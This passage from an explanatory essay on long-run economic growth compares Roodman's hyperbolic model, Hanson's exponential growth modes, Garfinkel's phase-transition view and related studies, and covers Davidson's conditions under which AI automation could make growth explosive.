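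The gap arises because expected growth in the model depends only on the current level of output. The model treats decades of slow growth as bad luck that doesn't otherwise affect expected growth afterward, so its forecast assumes that growth will immediately return to the long-run curve.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. In hyperbolic growth, 1/g falls by B every year, so the time needed to get from a growth rate of g to 30% is

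(1/B)·(1/g − 1/0.30)

With B at 0.55, growth would take 20 years to reach 30% from a starting rate of 7%, 46 years from 3.5% and 85 years from 2%. Counting from 2019, it would reach 30% in 2039, 2065 or 2104. From the actual 2019 rate of 2.9%, it would take 57 years. The strength of the acceleration is the same in every case, so these differences come entirely from the starting rate.

The first of these dates is close to 2043, the median Davidson gets by simulating Roodman's model. To correct the starting point, he built a cruder model that begins with the current growth rate. It divides history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, calculates how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and projects forward by drawing from those changes at random. Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% each time output doubled, much as in Roodman's fit.

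Starting from actual growth delays the median date of explosive growth by 30 to 50 years. Also giving some extra weight to recent history makes the median 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. Davidson thinks that Roodman's model is too aggressive, and that this one is too cautious because growth should return part of the way to its trend. Neither correction addresses his other objection, about why growth accelerated.

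### When more output stopped bringing more people

A single accelerating trend requires that more output leads to more of everything that produces output, including people. Roodman's equation doesn't include population, but it is a simplified version of models in which population rises with output. Davidson thinks this link broke in developed countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall. Capital and technology still grew with output, but he thinks they were not enough on their own to keep growth accelerating.

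On this view, the theory predicts the slow growth of recent decades once its main assumption fails. The date 1880 makes the timing seem more exact than it is. World output growth kept rising until the 1960s, when world population growth also peaked. Output growth probably rose for so long because the change in family size reached poorer countries later and some of them were catching up with richer ones. The end of the population feedback also can't explain why growth from 1820 to 1913 was so much faster than the earlier trend. Davidson accepts that important structural changes happened around the Industrial Revolution and that increasing returns are only part of the explanation.

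Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) is one of the models Davidson relies on to explain both periods. It belongs to a family that economists call semi-endogenous: technology comes from research, but its long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. In a simplified form, with R researchers and technology A,

growth rate of technology = r·R / A^(1−φ)

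The constant r measures research productivity, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, technology A can grow at a constant rate only if the number of researchers R grows 1−φ times as fast. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology therefore settles at a growth rate of n/(1−φ). An estimate from American data puts φ at about −2.1, so if the number of researchers grew 4% a year, technology would grow about 1.3% a year.

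Before birth rates fell, the feedback between population and ideas kept raising the population growth rate, n. In Jones's model, as in Kremer's fuller one, population growth eventually falls as incomes rise, and the acceleration stops. The same research equation applies in both periods, and the difference between them comes from how families respond to income.

Because land is fixed, the early acceleration also requires land's share of output to be below 1/(1−φ). Jones chose a φ of 0.5 after trying several values, which makes the limit 2, and no share can be that high. With the American estimate, the limit is about 0.32, just under the one-third that Kremer considered a generous figure for land's share. A share of one-third would therefore just prevent acceleration, but growth would still accelerate with a share below 0.32, even with returns to research diminishing this sharply.

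Jones's model also has a rising share of people doing research around the Industrial Revolution. This helps it match the surge that Roodman's four-parameter model doesn't capture, but it means the model combines a smooth feedback with a structural change. A good match to history therefore doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from each. Davidson gives about a 75% probability that population growth is the ultimate source of the steady modern rise in incomes. If so, income growth should slow this century as population growth slows, unless something other than people takes over research.

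### How AI could restore the feedback

AI could accelerate growth if it replaced human workers, because firms can build more machines when output rises. Davidson's condition for this in a semi-endogenous model is that k/(1−k) is greater than 1−φ, where k is capital's share in both ordinary production and research. If φ is −2, the right side is 3. At the present capital share of about 0.4, the left side is 0.67. If machines could do all human work and land kept a share of 0.1, k would be 0.9 and the left side would be 9.

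This result depends on very wide automation, because even one essential task that still needed people could hold back the whole economy. Even if AI could do all human work, Davidson says only that the chance of explosive growth is more than one in three. But the calculation uses present-day estimates of capital's share and of returns to research, so it doesn't depend on B or on guesses about output in the year 1. A 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek likewise derives conditions for explosive growth without fitting a trend to long-run history.

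## Fitting separate growth modes and comparing the models

In Roodman's fit, growth runs below the curve until 1700 and then above it until about 1980. Separate growth eras would leave errors of that kind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had fitted a model with separate eras twenty years earlier. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, working paper, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a series of exponential growth modes.

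### Hanson's model

Hanson starts from De Long's output series but replaces Deevey's population figures for the distant past with genetic estimates, which gives 54 observations. His simpler model sums four exponential curves, all of which grow from the beginning. Each curve has a size and a growth rate, so the model has eight parameters.

The other version has three modes and combines any two of them, x and y, as follows:

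total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch between modes more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The model again has eight parameters: three sizes, three growth rates and a value of a for each of the two transitions.

| Mode | Four-curve sum: doubling time | Largest from | Three-mode version: doubling time | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
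| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimates the parameter *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. He takes this to mean that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour. His estimate for the change from farming to industry is 0.094, which suggests that farming and industry helped each other.

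These values imply very different transitions to farming and to industry. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. Farming's weight takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy of industry's doubling times, with the midpoint in 2020. Hanson's preferred version therefore has growth speeding up smoothly from about 1800 until well into the twenty-third century, so over the whole period with good data it looks much like continuous acceleration.

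The average error is 1.8% for the four-curve sum and 1.7% for the three-mode version, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the modes more than it should, because a hyperbola has only two or three parameters and Hanson measures its error without allowing for shocks that carry over into later growth, which Roodman's model includes.

Hanson also checked what the model would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve sum gives a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The three-mode version gives only a 22-fold rise. It has done worse since, this time by predicting too much growth. Its estimates imply growth of about 5.4% a year in the 2010s, when recorded growth was 3.5%. Output in Hanson's series rises about twice as much over the twentieth century as in Roodman's, which could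 explain about 0.7 percentage points of the gap.

### Growth that depends on the date

Roodman objects that in this model the dynamics behind every economic revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to become visible. Taken literally, the model implies that an industrial sector that doubles every 15 years has doubled about 135 times since the year 1, so its output that year would have been far below a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

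Roodman's underlying objection is that growth in Hanson's model depends on the date and not on the state of the economy. If a plague halved every sector at once, the growth rate in Hanson's model would not change, whereas in a hyperbolic model it would fall. Roodman notes that a system of equations for separately growing sectors could produce a sum of exponentials, but Hanson doesn't use one to justify the model.

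Hanson suggests a partial answer in his paper. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or the number of chances to discover one may rise with the size of the economy. Under either idea, growth would depend on the state of the economy. But Hanson did not fit a model with these features, and the second idea is close to the hyperbolic view, since a larger economy would tend to speed up sooner.

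### Garfinkel's regressions

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes testing the farming era by fitting the growth equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one observation at a time. B does not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750, although it is significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes 0 (exponential growth), but the upper end is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.56 for population, so the test has little power to distinguish between them.

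When the intervals are weighted by length, B is instead significantly above 0 for most of the period. This is mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which makes up more than 40% of the time before 1750. Without that interval, B is again not significantly different from 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's and HYDE's growth rates also differ most for the 10,000 to 5000 BCE interval.

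Garfinkel argues more generally that a single lasting jump in the growth rate also produces a B above 0. Suppose an economy doesn't grow before 1700 and grows at a steady 2% a year afterwards. A regression on the whole period will show that the economy grows faster when it is larger, even though size has no effect on growth in either era.

The invented growth-mode economy in the first section shows how large this effect can be. It grows at 0.1% a year when its level is 165 and at 1.7% when its level is 6,669. The exponent linking those two points is ln(17)/ln(40.4), or about 0.77, even though B is 0 within each era. A high B fitted to all of history therefore shows that growth increased, which everyone accepts, but doesn't show that it increased gradually.

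One of Roodman's two criticisms of this work is that Garfinkel often tested whether B was 1, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this and said that, with accurate data, he would want an estimate of B not significantly below 0.5 before calling the record consistent with hyperbolic growth.

The other concerns the errors. If a model is a curve plus an unspecified error, any curve fits, because the error accounts for whatever the curve misses. To compare models, researchers have to state how the errors arise and check that they behave that way. Garfinkel accepted this too, but thinks the early data are too poor for this to matter much. Roodman's model specifies its errors, but they fail his test of independence. He grants that growth may be better described as episodic, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

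### The case for a phase transition

Unlike Hanson, who describes clean exponential eras, Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth before industry was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. In this account, the Industrial Revolution then removed some barrier or started a new feedback. He leans towards this account over hyperbolic growth but calls the two "at least comparably plausible".

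Part of Garfinkel's case is that most prominent economic historians describe a change in the process of growth. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, while coal stayed unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning fuel therefore paid off there when they would not have elsewhere. Manufacturing and trade also encouraged literacy and numeracy, and the resulting technology made further invention profitable. Joel Mokyr gives more weight to the growth of useful knowledge, which Garfinkel thinks contributed much less to economic growth before industrialisation than after it.

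Christiano questions how much weight these accounts deserve, since people identified the agricultural and industrial revolutions from much the same patchy evidence that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel replies that the historians draw on much more evidence than estimates of world output, but concedes that they disagree widely about causes.

It is also hard to explain where the takeoff happened with a theory based on population. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, is usually thought to have made little technological progress in the same period. Christiano considers this ordinary noise. In a model where random shocks can move a takeoff by about 500 years, China could have followed a few centuries later.

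The two also disagreed about whether Europe was already exceptional. Christiano cited population growth of about 60% between 1500 and 1700, faster than any earlier society could have sustained for long. Garfinkel replied that McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled in the two centuries after 1000, yet China did not industrialise. China's population surged again in the eighteenth century, but Garfinkel attributed that mainly to American crops and wider markets. One set of estimates shows Chinese income per person falling by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. Christiano accepted that this surge looked temporary, but still expected innovation to pick up again within some centuries. Contingent local causes are compatible with a smooth world trend, so Britain's lead is stronger evidence against a precise hyperbola than against a noisy one.

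Garfinkel also lists ways farming economies differed from industrial ones. Farming economies got most of their energy from plants, had a fixed supply of good land, and did almost no organised research. Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because factors that vary independently would produce gradual change. Garfinkel thinks the factors could have triggered one another. Fossil fuels can't account for the whole acceleration, because growth had risen well before the nineteenth century, and Garfinkel says coal mattered little until then.

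Christiano's main statistical objection is that three exponentials use more parameters than a hyperbola and still fit the period after 1500 very badly. Hanson's results partly support this. The four-curve sum needs its 58-year mode to fit the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Hanson thinks that mode serves only to slow the transition. Garfinkel answers that a transition spreading unevenly from country to country need not look like two exponentials added together. That is reasonable, but the growth-modes account becomes very hard to test if the transition can take any shape.

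Christiano and Garfinkel also differ over how much the recent centuries should count. Christiano expects growth to speed up every so many doublings of output, however many years those doublings take. In Roodman's series, output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. By that measure, the last five centuries contain more evidence than the previous 11,500 years. Garfinkel thinks the recent centuries are little help in choosing between the theories, since both are meant to explain the modern rise and they differ on what came before it.

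### Between one curve and separate modes

Some researchers combine hyperbolic growth with breaks. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, Nielsen (2015) plots the reciprocal of population, which falls in a straight line when B is 1. He finds three such lines, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950 CE, and no takeoff at the Industrial Revolution.

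The first break is hard to reconcile with a single growth process. For a given population, growth is 6.5 times slower after the break than before it, and the fitted rate drops from 0.25% a year in 500 BCE to about 0.07% in 500 CE. Many of the published estimates for the period after 400 CE copy one another, so their close agreement is weaker evidence of excellent data than Nielsen takes it to be.

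Yakovenko (2025) uses the same kind of plot in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, with a series that relies on HYDE before 1800, and finds a sharp change where Nielsen finds a straight line. Population grows exponentially until about 3000 BCE, tripling roughly every three thousand years, and then grows slightly faster than exponentially. Around 1693 it switches to a hyperbola about four times as steep, and growth slows after 2000.

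In Yakovenko's model, the growth rate before the switch is a constant plus an amount proportional to population. His estimates, combined with HYDE's population figures, give growth of about 0.04% a year in 5000 BCE and 0.08% in 1500, so the rate roughly doubles while population rises 26-fold. He attributes the switch in 1693 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although that is early for coal to have had such an effect on the whole world.

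*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) examines growth rates directly. It finds two early periods of exponential growth, with growth about 4.5 times faster after 5500 BCE, followed by more than 500 years in antiquity when population stayed near 200 million. Growth later became steeper and followed a hyperbola for about 290 years of the industrial era, before that trend reversed over the last six decades. The paper uses 206 data points, but these come from numerically smoothing scattered estimates, so the number overstates how much independent information it has.

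Both 2025 studies find nearly exponential growth early on and hyperbolic growth only in recent centuries. This pattern is closer to Garfinkel's phase transition than to one continuous hyperbola, but neither study can be more reliable than the early population figures it uses.

Economists have also built models in which gradual change leads to an abrupt transition. In a typical two-sector model, farming needs land and industry needs much less. At first, industrial methods are too unproductive to be worth using. Once technology improves enough, workers and capital move into industry, scarce land no longer limits output, and growth rises. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes argued that even a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

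Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" adds parents' choices about how many children to have and how much to educate them. Roodman considers it perhaps the most comprehensive model of this type because it can explain Malthusian conditions, the Industrial Revolution and the later fall in birth rates together. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura's model has both a low-income and a high-income equilibrium, so luck can affect which one a society reaches. Growth in models like these depends on the state of the economy, so Roodman's objection to Hanson doesn't apply to them. But they mostly explain one transition and don't provide a general rule for when the next will come.

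### The missing formal comparison

No published study appears to have fitted a random hyperbolic model and a random episodic model to the same long-run data and compared how likely the data are under each. Hanson compares smooth curves, and Roodman tests his model against a single exponential. Garfinkel compares an exponential with a strict hyperbola and finds that the exponential fits better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Christiano predicted that Roodman's model would beat a series of exponentials on China's population data if both allowed for noise and measurement error, but he did not report a full test.

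A fair test would have to penalise extra parameters. Roodman's model has four, and Hanson's would have at least nine, including one for the size of random shocks. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, five extra parameters are justified on Roodman's 35 observations only if they make the data more than about 7,000 times as likely. An episodic model might meet that threshold, given the streaks in the errors of Roodman's model, but errors in the early data could also decide the result.

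The closest formal work is on additive growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In the growth equation, B for productivity is −1 between jumps, so percentage growth slowly falls until the next jump. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, use Bayesian methods to compare the additive model with exponential growth and find strong evidence for the additive model in American data. They do not compare either model with a hyperbolic model of world output.

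### What growth modes imply for the future

Hanson's model leads to a more extreme forecast than Roodman's. In the three-mode version, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. In the later version of the paper, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days within the next century. A passage quoted by Econlib is more specific, giving a doubling time of seven to sixteen days, starting within about seventy years.

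Such precision is hard to justify from two or three past jumps. The four-curve sum gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years, and the four-year figure means growth of only 19% a year, below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The timing is even less certain. If industry had to add as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson instead gets 2067 or 2075 by counting how many times each mode doubles while it is the largest. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

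Roodman points out that a sequence of growth modes could also produce a singularity. If each mode lasted for about the same number of doublings and grew 150 times as fast as the last, it would take 1/150 as long. An infinite series of modes would then fit into a finite time.

Garfinkel thinks the growth-modes view only slightly weakens the case for expecting an explosion in growth. Growth has jumped twice, and he argues that this alone should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions, though he doesn't say when it would happen.

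Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion in *A note on historical economic growth*. He thinks continuous acceleration fits the record reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that the record may turn out to be a mixture of continuous acceleration and separate growth modes. If separate modes fit better, he would consider his argument for a growth explosion this century somewhat weaker but still broadly right, because the growth models that predict an explosion from full automation don't depend on the shape of the historical curve.
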